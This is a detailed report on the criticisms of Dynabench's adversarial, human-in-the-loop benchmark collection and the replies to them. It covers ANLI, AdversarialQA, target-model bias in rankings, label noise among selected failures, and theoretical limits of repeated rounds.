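# Criticisms of Dynabench's adversarial data collection and the replies to them

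## How Dynabench collects data and what its authors claimed

Dynabench is an open-source web platform for testing language models. People use it to write examples that a current model will get wrong but another person will get right. Researchers then use those examples to test and train later models. Facebook AI, the research arm of what is now Meta, launched the platform on 24 September 2020 with four tasks in English. Because the examples are written to fool a particular model, critics soon asked whether they are a fair test of other models and whether training on them makes models more reliable in general.

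### Benchmarks that wore out

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. By 2020, models were matching human scores on the best-known benchmarks increasingly quickly. According to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), models took about 18 years to reach human-level scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years to pass humans on the image collection ImageNet, and about one year on GLUE, a bundle of nine language tasks. Bowman and Dahl (2021) report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the organisers of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, asked researchers to submit tasks in 2019 but had to leave most of them out, because Google's language model BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. Models soon caught up with humans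 on the remaining eight tasks. Bowman and Dahl add that models had long since passed human annotators on SQuAD 2, a reading test over Wikipedia passages.

Yet the same models, which topped the leaderboards, failed on small sets of simple cases that tested the skills the benchmarks covered. Adding one relevant sentence to a passage could make a question-answering model answer incorrectly.

The two most important tasks in this report are natural language inference (NLI) and extractive question answering. In NLI, the task is to decide whether a passage entails a second sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, if a news item describes a goose that ran on to a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name, the correct label for a sentence saying that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name is "entailment". In extractive question answering, the model answers by marking a span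 of text in a given passage. If the passage mentions Louisiana's bounty on a rodent called the nutria, and the question asks which state offers the bounty, the model has to mark "Louisiana".

Most benchmarks for these tasks use IID ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation. Researchers gather one pool of examples, train a model on most of it and test on the rest, so the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Any quirk in the pool then appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers call an accidental pattern that lets a model guess the label without doing the task an annotation artifact. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), for example, a model can do well from the second sentence of each pair alone. In one kind of test about pictures, the answer to a "how many" question is so often "2" that a model scores higher by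 guessing it.

### One round, step by step

Dynabench's remedy is adversarial collection, in which people write new examples while seeing a target model's answers and earn a reward when the model is wrong. In standard collection, people write examples with no model present. Researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina had already developed the adversarial procedure for a dataset called ANLI. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe it in detail in *Adversarial NLI*, and one of their examples shows most of the steps.

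A crowdworker saw a Wikipedia passage explaining that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker was given the target label "contradiction" and had to write a sentence that contradicted the passage but that the model would label incorrectly. The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model immediately gave a probability for each label, with the highest for "entailment". The worker then explained the error. If the model had been right, the worker would have tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

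Nobody knows yet whether the model or the worker is wrong, so two other people label the pair, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Here two of the three chose "contradiction" and one chose "neutral", and the example was kept.

After each round, the researchers split the data. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors, while the training set also includes unchecked examples that the model got right. Some writers' work appears in the test set but never in the training set, so that a model cannot score well by learning one person's habits. The researchers then train a new model on the new and older data, and use it as the target for the next round. Repeating this cycle with a retrained target each time is called dynamic adversarial collection.

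Dynabench put this procedure on a public website and adapted it to each task. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a tool that shows writers which words most influenced the model's answer. For sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral), they gave some writers a sentence from a real review to edit, and found the results more varied than sentences written from scratch. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. These methods are expensive. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with roughly $0.50 for an SNLI example.

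The platform's main statistic is the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirm ÷ all examples

If writers submit 1,000 examples, the model disagrees with the writer on 400, and checkers side with the writer on 330 of those, the rate is 33%. Kiela and colleagues gave these figures for the first four tasks in 2021:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
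|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They took the numbers as clear evidence that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed.

The 33.24% error rate for NLI also seems too high for the full dataset. ANLI's three rounds supply about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples, and Nie and colleagues put the confirmed error rate over those rounds at 9.52%. Even if all of the thousand or so newer examples had fooled the model, the pooled rate would be only about 10%. The 33.24% may describe the fourth round alone, but Kiela and colleagues do not explain the gap in their main text. The figure is a poor basis for claims about how often people fool models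 in general.

### How researchers built ANLI and AdversarialQA

Much of the later argument rests on two datasets that predate the platform and became its first rounds for NLI and question answering.

Writers produced ANLI in three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last. In the first round, they faced a single BERT model trained on SNLI and a similar corpus, MultiNLI. They wrote about 19,000 examples, of which 18.33% were confirmed model errors. For the second round, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, and added the first round's examples to its training data. The confirmed error rate fell to 8.07% over some 47,000 examples. The third round added the second round's examples to the training data and extended the passages beyond Wikipedia to news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to articles. It produced more than 100,000 examples, with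 a confirmed error rate of 8.60%. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the other two.

In rounds two and three, the target was an "ensemble" of several RoBERTa models that the researchers had trained from different random starting points. The system picked one at random for each turn, rather than having them vote, so that writers could not rely on the weaknesses of a single model.

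Two features of ANLI recur in the disputes. The first is that its test sets contain only confirmed model errors, so the first round's BERT model scores zero on that round's test set by design. The second is that checkers did not confirm many of the apparent errors. In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.59% of examples, but checkers confirmed errors on only 8.07%, about half as many. The proportion was similar in the third round.

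*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the University College London paper that introduced AdversarialQA, examined how the choice of target model changes the data. It compared three separate collections, which targeted BiDAF (an older model without BERT's large-scale pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had been trained on SQuAD 1.1, an earlier version of the reading test, and the question writers used its Wikipedia passages. Each collection yielded 12,000 questions (10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing).

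Deciding whether the model had failed took a little arithmetic, because two answers can differ slightly and both be right. The researchers used F1, a measure of word overlap. Let P be the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, and R the share of the human's words that appear in the model's. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the human marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Any F1 above 0.4 counted as a correct answer from the model, and the writer had to try again. Only questions the model got wrong went into the dataset. This rule is stricter than ANLI's, which kept failed attempts to fool the model in its training data.

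Writers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. For the validation and test sets, the researchers kept a question only if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. That held for 87.95% of the questions written against BiDAF and 82.63% of those written against RoBERTa. People still found the remaining RoBERTa questions harder. On the test questions, a randomly chosen human checker had an F1 score of 78.5 for the BiDAF set and 73.7 for the RoBERTa set. A stronger target model therefore led writers to produce questions that were harder for people as well as models, including some on which people disagreed.

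### What the authors claimed

Dynabench reflects Kiela and colleagues' view that average performance is much less interesting than worst-case performance, because a system must handle the worst case when people depend on it. This is mostly a judgement about priorities, which no experiment could settle. Someone who wants to know which of two models performs better on ordinary text may reasonably care about the average.

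Their next claim is that adversarial collection tests models better. Meta AI made the strongest version of this claim in its launch announcement, which said that the process "cannot saturate", will be less prone to artifacts, and measures something closer to real use. The reasoning relies on a comparison with exams. A student can cram for a written exam with fixed questions, but an oral examiner notices the cramming and asks something else. Similarly, writers would easily fool a model that always answers "2". They would add many counterexamples to the dataset, and the next model would have to learn to do better.

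That argument fits live testing, in which people try to fool a particular model and the researchers count how often they succeed. It fits less well when the researchers freeze a round's examples and use them to score other models, because a frozen test cannot adapt. Dynabench offers both kinds of measurement, and most of the later criticism concerns the frozen sets. By April 2021 the authors had become more cautious about frozen sets, writing only that such datasets "may also last longer as benchmarks".

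They also claimed that the data trains better models, so that each round feeds the next in a "virtuous cycle". Their main evidence was that performance improved when researchers replaced some SNLI and MultiNLI training examples with an equal number from ANLI, especially when training sets were small. The hate speech project also gave some support. After four rounds, its model reached 94% on HateCheck, an independent suite of diagnostic cases, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. But Kiela and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary hate speech data, so the gain could be due as much to extra data and trained analysts as to the adversarial method. They call the value of adversarial data for training in general "less clear" than its value for evaluation, and recommend mixing it with ordinary data.

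Dynabench's method applied only to classification and span extraction, where software can immediately check whether the model erred. Summaries and translations have no single right answer, so the platform could not easily determine whether a writer had fooled the model. The Dynabench paper suggested recasting such tasks as multiple choice or asking the writer whether the output was good enough, and left the problem to further research.

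### The people on each side

The main papers appeared within eight months in 2021, and their author lists overlap a good deal. The Dynabench paper, from April, has nineteen authors, including four of the six who made ANLI and three of the five who made AdversarialQA. In the same month, Bowman and Dahl, of New York University and Google, responded to the documentation on Dynabench's website, arguing that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. The Dynabench paper has its own section of objections and replies, but it is not a response to Bowman and Dahl's paper.

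Two experiments on training followed, both with Dynabench authors on the team. In June, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reported mostly unfavourable results. Two of its four authors had also written the Dynabench paper. In October, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reported more favourable results from a study over many rounds, and three of its four authors had written the Dynabench paper. Douwe Kiela, the Dynabench paper's first author, worked on both studies, so their different results do not reflect a divide between insiders and outsiders. The main test of fairness came from outside the Dynabench team. In November, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), whose four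 authors included Bowman, reported that model rankings could shift with the choice of target model.

Critics and Dynabench authors took part in the same workshop on the method in July 2022. Bowman gave an invited talk against using it to build fixed benchmarks, then joined a panel with Kiela, according to the programme in the DADC Workshop's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). Six of the proceedings' nine editors were Dynabench authors, and the volume included the paper by Phang and colleagues.

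By then the platform had grown from four tasks to 24, with 559,229 examples, according to *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022). Facebook handed it to the engineering consortium MLCommons, which later merged the project with DataPerf, a series of contests about data quality whose leaderboards Dynabench already hosted. The joint group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, lists finding a sustainable funding model among its goals. MLCommons showed the platform's code as last updated on 25 July 2025.

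## Arguments and theory on whether a model's failures make a valid test

Bowman and Dahl made the fullest case against using a model's failures as a test. They agreed with Dynabench's creators that the old benchmarks were no longer adequate, but called collecting failures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fixing them. They considered it unnecessary because researchers can repair the faults of ordinary IID tests directly, and insufficient because one model's errors may not represent the task well.

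### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl's first criterion for a benchmark is validity. If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the range of language people use in its domain and check every skill the task requires. It also has to be free enough of artifacts that no model can approach human scores by using a shortcut.

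The second is reliable labels. Some labels are wrong because annotators were careless or the instructions were vague, but people also disagree for good reasons. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have classed burritos as sandwiches. On questions like this, a model can outscore any one person by learning which answer annotators usually give, without understanding the sentences better.

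Third, a benchmark needs statistical power, meaning enough questions, or hard enough ones, to detect any important difference between two models. Fourth, it should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. In 2021, Bowman and Dahl believed no benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four criteria.

The two sides differ least over bias. Bowman and Dahl wanted separate bias tests alongside the main score, and Kiela and colleagues planned to score models on fairness as well as accuracy. The dispute is mainly about validity, and to a lesser extent about labels and statistical power.

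### Two ways a test of failures can mislead

A test that keeps only the questions a target model gets wrong can lose coverage. Suppose the candidate questions for a reading test cover dates, negation and arithmetic, and the target model handles negation perfectly. The final test will contain no negation questions, so a later model that is worse at negation will not score lower for it.

Bowman and Dahl make this point about "adversarial filtering", a term that usually means removing examples that are easy for a target model from an existing dataset, though they also use it for Dynabench. Filtering can only remove questions, whereas a person trying to fool a model may think of a kind of question that no ordinary dataset contains. Adversarial collection can therefore widen coverage in some places while losing it in others.

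The other danger is that the test rewards a model for being different without being better. Suppose there are 100 questions. Target model A fails 20 of them, and those 20 become the test. Models B and C then take it:

| Model | Errors on all 100 | Errors on A's 20 failures | Accuracy on all 100 | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 80% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

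The test contains only questions that the target model, A, got wrong. B outranks C on it despite making twice as many errors overall, because fifteen of B's errors are on questions that A answered correctly. C might be a direct improvement on A that has fixed half of A's mistakes and added none, yet it scores worse than B, which is no more accurate than A. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a research team could exploit this deliberately by pretraining a model on data that the target never saw, so that the two models' unusual mistakes would not coincide. Phang and colleagues later measured how far the rankings of real models shift.

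In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a talk at the 2022 workshop, Bowman applied the same reasoning to people. Anyone who makes some errors or debatable judgements would score 0% on a test made up of those cases, however well they read. A score on such a test therefore cannot show how good a model is in absolute terms. Bowman called the method "unfixably broken" for building test sets, but thought it promising for training, analysing models and comparing the robustness of a known group of models.

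That last use resembles the "adversarial competition" that Bowman and Dahl had already allowed. People attack each of several systems separately, and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures, so no single model's errors define the test for the others. Bowman and Dahl suggested holding such contests periodically, alongside frequent testing on a conventional benchmark. Dynabench's live error rates could support such a comparison if writers of similar skill attacked every model under the same conditions, though the objection to frozen test sets would remain.

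### Difficulty, size and cost

Adversarial collection seems to have an advantage in statistical power. If models get nearly everything right, most questions don't help distinguish them, so the test has to be very large. Bowman and Dahl accept that a reliable and difficult dataset can be smaller. They say a few thousand questions are usually enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, although it also removes one in twenty errors.

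That estimate looks high for a simple comparison. If two models take separate random samples of questions, the number needed is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to be detected. This gives 0.16/0.0001 = 1,600 in the first case and 0.0196/0.000001 = 19,600 in the second, about 12 times as many. Even so, a test of strong models becomes expensive unless its questions are hard.

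But hard questions are useful only if they separate better models from worse ones, and a question that every model fails does not. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) used a statistical method from educational testing to study which of 29 datasets best distinguished strong models. Worse, hard questions can rank models in the wrong order, as in the example of A, B and C. The 20 hard questions separate B and C by 25 percentage points, compared with ten on the full set, but reverse their order. Adding more questions chosen the same way would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

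Bowman and Dahl preferred larger, better-checked IID tests. They doubted that experts should write whole benchmarks, because experts tend to favour the phenomena they already study. Instead, experts could fill gaps in a crowdsourced test or guide the crowdworkers as they write. In one Chinese NLI project, researchers offered bonuses for examples that avoided overused words.

Bowman and Dahl optimistically assume that writing an NLI pair takes a minute and labelling it takes 45 seconds. At $15 an hour, 500,000 pairs with ten labels each would cost about $1.06 million, almost nine-tenths of it for labels. Some of that labelling may be poor value. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers on a fixed budget of noisy labels is to label more examples once each. At Bowman and Dahl's rates, the same money would buy about 2.4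 million pairs with one label each. Repeated labels can still reveal where people genuinely disagree, which the theorem doesn't consider.

By 2022, Bowman was less insistent that benchmarks be large. Large-scale pretraining meant that a benchmark no longer needed a big training set, and small, carefully made tests had become safer to use.

### Dynabench's answers

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. Asked whether their method would lead to unnatural data, they replied, "Yes, that is a real risk." They pointed out that all crowdsourced text is somewhat artificial. They recommended combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, to capture both the average and the worst case.

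This addresses the loss of coverage well, since questions that the target finds easy can still appear in the ordinary part. It also corrects the rankings, but only if the proportion of ordinary questions is high enough. B is five marks ahead of C on the 20 adversarial questions. Each ordinary question adds 0.8 marks to B's expected total and 0.9 to C's, so C overtakes B only if the test has more than 50 ordinary questions. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid this problem but leave readers to decide which score matters more.

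The answer also assumes that good ordinary tests exist, but Dynabench was built because they were lacking. Natural data is easy to find for sentiment analysis, where reviews are plentiful, but much harder to find for NLI, because people seldom write passages paired with sentences to be judged against them. For tasks like NLI, someone still has to do the slow work that Bowman and Dahl recommend.

One reason *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives for not searching adversarially for failures is that adversarial examples generally do not match the corner cases that models meet in real use, unless users are trying to break the model. This objection weakens Dynabench's appeal to the worst case when the model is, say, a reading assistant, but much less when it is a hate speech filter, which people try to evade.

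Kiela and colleagues also considered the possibility that annotators would "overfit" to a model by concentrating on one weakness. Later models might then forget what earlier rounds had taught them. They proposed testing models on every round and on any good static test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compared this to software testing, where teams keep their old tests when they write new ones. As long as researchers kept the earlier rounds, Kiela and colleagues expected annotators to exploit any remaining biases until they were fixed "in the limit".

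Testing on every round catches forgetting, but only of things that some target once got wrong. If every target has handled negation well, negation is missing from every round, and only the static set can reveal that a new model is bad at it. If the new model becomes a target in the live process, writers can also discover the weakness and add examples of it to the next round.

Kiela and colleagues suggested using an ensemble of different models to reduce the danger that a dataset depends too much on its target. This works for the models inside the ensemble. If the test in the example took every question that either A or B failed, it would have 35 questions. A and B would each score 43% and C would score 71%, which is the right order. But a new model, D, could fail 20 of the other 65 questions, twice as many as C, and still score 100%. Kiela and colleagues called this problem with future models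 "a very valid criticism". They hoped that a varied ensemble of good models would come close enough, and noted that ANLI had not shown dramatically different results across models.

### What happens in the limit

The Dynabench paper offered no proof that repeated rounds would eventually remove a model's biases. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) tested mathematically whether such rounds lead to better models, which is a different question from whether they rank models fairly.

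In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Model builders train a classifier on the current data. It gets at most a share ε of those data wrong.
2. Annotators find all the cases in the whole task that the classifier gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix the original data with the errors from every round so far, in equal parts, and use the mixture for the next round.

The classifiers vote at the end. The theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists and, at first, that every label is correct. Real annotators miss many errors, so these assumptions favour Dynabench and make any negative result stronger.

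If the learners are perfect (ε = 0), the first classifier can be wrong only about cases missing from its training data. Annotators find those cases and add them. The second classifier gets them right, though it may make new errors elsewhere, and the third is right wherever either of the first two was wrong. No two classifiers share an error, so at least two of the three are right on any question, and their majority vote is always correct.

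Now let each classifier get up to ε of its training data wrong, and suppose the original data match the task. The first classifier errs on at most ε of the task. The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first one's errors. All its mistakes might fall in the second half, so it can repeat up to 2ε of the first classifier's errors. The two are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the task. By the same reasoning, the third shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail, so

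error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong in at most 0.11% of cases. This is a large improvement from three rounds, though the bound grows if the original data don't represent the task accurately.

More rounds do not guarantee an error rate below the order of ε², where ε is the share of its training data that a learner may get wrong. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the classifiers' combined vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the task. If ε is 5%, every classifier in this case misses the same small core, about 0.03% of the task, and also makes other errors of its own. Annotators report the core in every round, but it makes up only 2.5% of each classifier's errors, so a learner can keep missing it and stay within its 5% allowance. After 40 rounds, each old set of errors can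 be such a small part of the training data that a new classifier repeats one of them in full. This kind of forgetting was raised as a concern in the Dynabench paper, and keeping all the old data does not prevent it.

A more elaborate design does better in theory. The organisers run three rounds, treat the winning vote as a single model, and ask annotators for its errors. They do this three times and then take a vote of the three votes, using nine classifiers in all. The error is now at most 543ε³, and in the worst case at least ε³/2. The large constant matters in practice, as these figures for matching original data show:

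| Error allowed in each classifier (ε) | Three rounds: at most | More rounds, worst case: at least | Nested design: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75% | 0.031% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.005% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.001% | 0.054% |

The nested design offers a better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. The claim that progress can stall after three rounds also needs qualifying. In the table, the upper and lower bounds on the simple design's error differ by a factor of 88, so later rounds could still reduce the error a great deal without changing its order in ε.

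Shirali and colleagues simulated the process to see whether bad sequences arise outside the proof. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 50,000 examples from SNLI, keeping only the examples a base model had classified correctly so that a perfect score was possible. They then repeatedly trained small new models, giving more weight to earlier errors. The average error of the vote levelled off above zero in 100 runs on the images and 50 on SNLI. Runs in which the early models and the vote misclassified the same examples tended to end with higher error, much as the theorem's bad case would suggest.

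These results undermine any promise that annotators will always fix every bias in the limit. But a worst-case theorem shows only that a bad sequence can occur, not that it is typical. The theory also assumes a fixed ε, while Dynabench's organisers could switch to a stronger model between rounds, as ANLI's did when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa. The simulations used no human writers, and their models were tiny even by 2022 standards. Wallace and colleagues had already run 20 rounds with human writers, which tested more directly whether the training data keeps helping.

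### Wrong labels among the failures

The theory becomes less favourable when some labels are wrong. Shirali and colleagues assign random labels to a small share, δ, of the task and assume that δ exceeds ε. No model can predict random labels, so these cases keep appearing among the errors. They soon make up a substantial part of the data, and can continue to do so for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε.

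A simpler example shows why. Suppose a task has two possible answers, 2% of the labels are wrong, and a model is truly wrong 5% of the time, independently of the bad labels. An apparent failure can arise in two ways:

- The label is wrong and the model is right: 2% × 95% = 1.9% of all cases.
- The label is right and the model is wrong: 98% × 5% = 4.9% of all cases.

Bad labels therefore account for 1.9/6.8, or about 28%, of the apparent failures. If the model improves until it is truly wrong only 1% of the time, bad labels produce apparent failures on 1.98% of examples and real errors produce them on 0.98%. The share due to bad labels then rises to about 67%, even though the labels are no worse than before.

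Dynabench uses human checkers to remove such cases. If they caught nine in ten bad labels and rejected no good ones, the shares would fall to about 4% and 17%. So checking helps a great deal, but it has to become stricter as models improve. It works less well on debatable questions like the burrito one, where a second person may agree with the writer even though the model's answer is also reasonable.

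The same problem has appeared in other tests that select for difficulty. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, screened out questions that leading models could answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after researchers corrected the exam's faulty questions and answers, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on those items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 test photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled.

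Selecting failures does not always have this effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found about the same rate of label errors in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, as in ImageNet (10% against 11.1%). It also examined AdVQA, the closest of these cases to Dynabench because people wrote its questions about images to fool a model. The researchers expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2, an ordinary set of questions about images, but found fewer.

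## Measurements of how the target model affects scores and rankings

In the example of models A, B and C, testing on A's failures ranked B and C in the wrong order. Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters for real models. Human-written tests are expensive, so few differ only in their target. For their main experiment, the researchers instead applied adversarial filtering to existing tests. They also ran a smaller check on ANLI and AdversarialQA, which bears more directly on Dynabench.

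### Filtering the same test with 18 models

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite, an algorithm that researchers normally run on a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts. They changed it so that the test questions could not influence the filter. For MultiNLI, their version works as follows:

1. Train the target model on a tenth of the training examples, then use it to turn every training example and test question into a list of numbers.
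2. Pick 50,000 training examples at random and fit a weak classifier that guesses the label from those numbers. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
3. Have each classifier label all the test questions, along with the training examples it has not seen.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of guesses.
5. Remove every test question with a score of 0.75 or more. Remove the most predictable training examples above the same threshold, up to a limit of 10,000.
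6. Repeat with whatever remains, and stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training examples or the training set reaches a minimum size.

A test question is removed if at least 48 of the 64 classifiers answer it correctly. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

The researchers did this with 18 models, ranging from a small relative of BERT to versions of DeBERTa, one of the strongest model families of 2021. They filtered four tests: MultiNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then tested all 18 models, fully trained in separate runs, on every filtered version, so each model was both a target and a test subject.

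Tests filtered by stronger target models were harder for most models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. Random guessing would give about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, scores also fell but mostly stayed far above chance. On three of the four tests, the few weakest models did slightly better as the target got stronger, perhaps because weak targets leave behind questions that can't be answered with the simple shortcuts weak models use.

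The ranking of the models changed from one target to another on all four tests, so filtering did more than make the tests harder. The changes were greatest on MultiNLI and SNLI with strong targets. On the two common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher. A model did especially badly when the target used for filtering started from the same pretrained model. In that case, nearly every model fell several places and none rose.

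Annotators also disagreed more about the surviving questions. Five people had labelled each question in the MultiNLI and SNLI tests, and the datasets' makers had kept only those on which at least three agreed, so the lowest possible agreement was 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI test, 79.8% on the questions left after filtering with a large BERT model, and 73.2% on those left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested collecting more labels for such questions and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers, because accuracy against a majority vote is a poor measure when the vote is close.

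### Chance or bias

Phang and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong target removes most of the questions that any model can answer, so the models are close to guessing on the rest, and guesses produce random rankings. With the strongest filters on MultiNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%. If spread evenly over that range, they would be about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many of the models.

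This probably explains much of the disorder on those two tests. It explains less of the disorder on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the order varied even though most scores were far from chance level. It does not explain why models fell in the rankings when the filter used their own base model. Random noise would push down the top models, which cannot rise, but it would move models in the middle up about as often as down. A larger test would reduce the noise but not the bias against models that share the filter's base model.

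### What happened on human-written tests

In the smaller check, Phang and colleagues trained the models only on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI and AdversarialQA. On ANLI's first round, which targeted BERT, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third rounds, which targeted RoBERTa, most models scored at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and the large RoBERTa model scored well below it. On AdversarialQA, a stronger target generally lowered every model's score, though almost all still scored above 20 F1.

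Only two of the 18 models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, had served as targets for these datasets, and neither was among the strongest filters in the main experiment. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no strong conclusion about human-written tests. But Nie and colleagues had already published figures that show the same pattern in more detail. The models in this table had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI:

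| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI, familiar sources | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| MultiNLI, new sources | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| ANLI round 1 (target: BERT) | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2 (target: RoBERTa) | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3 (target: RoBERTa) | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher on every ordinary test but lower on both rounds that targeted RoBERTa models. The gap in round 2 could be chance, since the test has only 1,000 examples. The gap in round 3 is 6.7 points on 1,200 examples, nearly four times its standard error. The RoBERTa tested here was not itself a target, since the targets had also trained on other data, including earlier ANLI rounds. The penalty therefore extends to models closely related to the target, as it did in the filtering experiment.

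ANLI's results did not differ dramatically across models, as Kiela and colleagues said, but a gap of a few points can reverse a ranking.

ANLI may be harsher on its target model than AFLite in one respect, because its test sets contain only questions the target got wrong, while AFLite keeps a question that 47 of 64 classifiers answer correctly. The two methods may also distort a test's content differently, since ANLI's human writers can add new kinds of questions and AFLite's filtering cannot.

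The finding about disputed labels applies less well to ANLI, because its examples had to pass human checks. Checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. These figures almost certainly exclude the rejected examples, since checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds. Checking seems to have kept the labels about as reliable as those of ordinary datasets, but it meant discarding a lot of work.

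For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguistics expert classify all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning they required, which took several hundred hours. The expert disagreed with the label on 2% to 3% of the examples and found about 3% ambiguous. These figures don't suggest the large share of doubtful labels that strong filters leave, although all three authors also worked on Dynabench.

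The same analysis found that the test's content changed from round to round. Reasoning about numbers was involved in 40.8% of first-round examples, 38.5% of second-round examples and 20.3% of third-round examples. The target models may have learned from earlier rounds, so that numbers stopped fooling them. The third round also drew on new sources, which could account for much of the drop. Only 3.5% of its fiction examples involved reasoning about numbers, compared with 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples.

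### Ensembles and models that do not exist yet

Using several targets at once may not reduce this kind of bias if the targets are too alike. The ensemble in ANLI's later rounds contained only RoBERTa models, and the data were still biased against RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues inferred that writers had found weaknesses shared by the whole model class. For the fourth round, Kiela and colleagues therefore combined two different architectures.

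Phang and colleagues thought that a varied ensemble might spread the penalty more evenly, and that suitably weighting the questions selected with different target models might make the rankings more stable. They had not tested either idea. They also pointed out that an ensemble takes more compute to run and would not fix the low agreement, since filtering with each of their models lowered it.

A recent experiment casts doubt on Kiela and colleagues' hope that good current models could stand in for future ones. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each. Haiku answered each item eight times with the options shuffled, and Ovcharov removed every item it answered correctly at least five times.

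On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku guessed correctly only 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used to filter the items, still got 51.5% without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that better models could still use.

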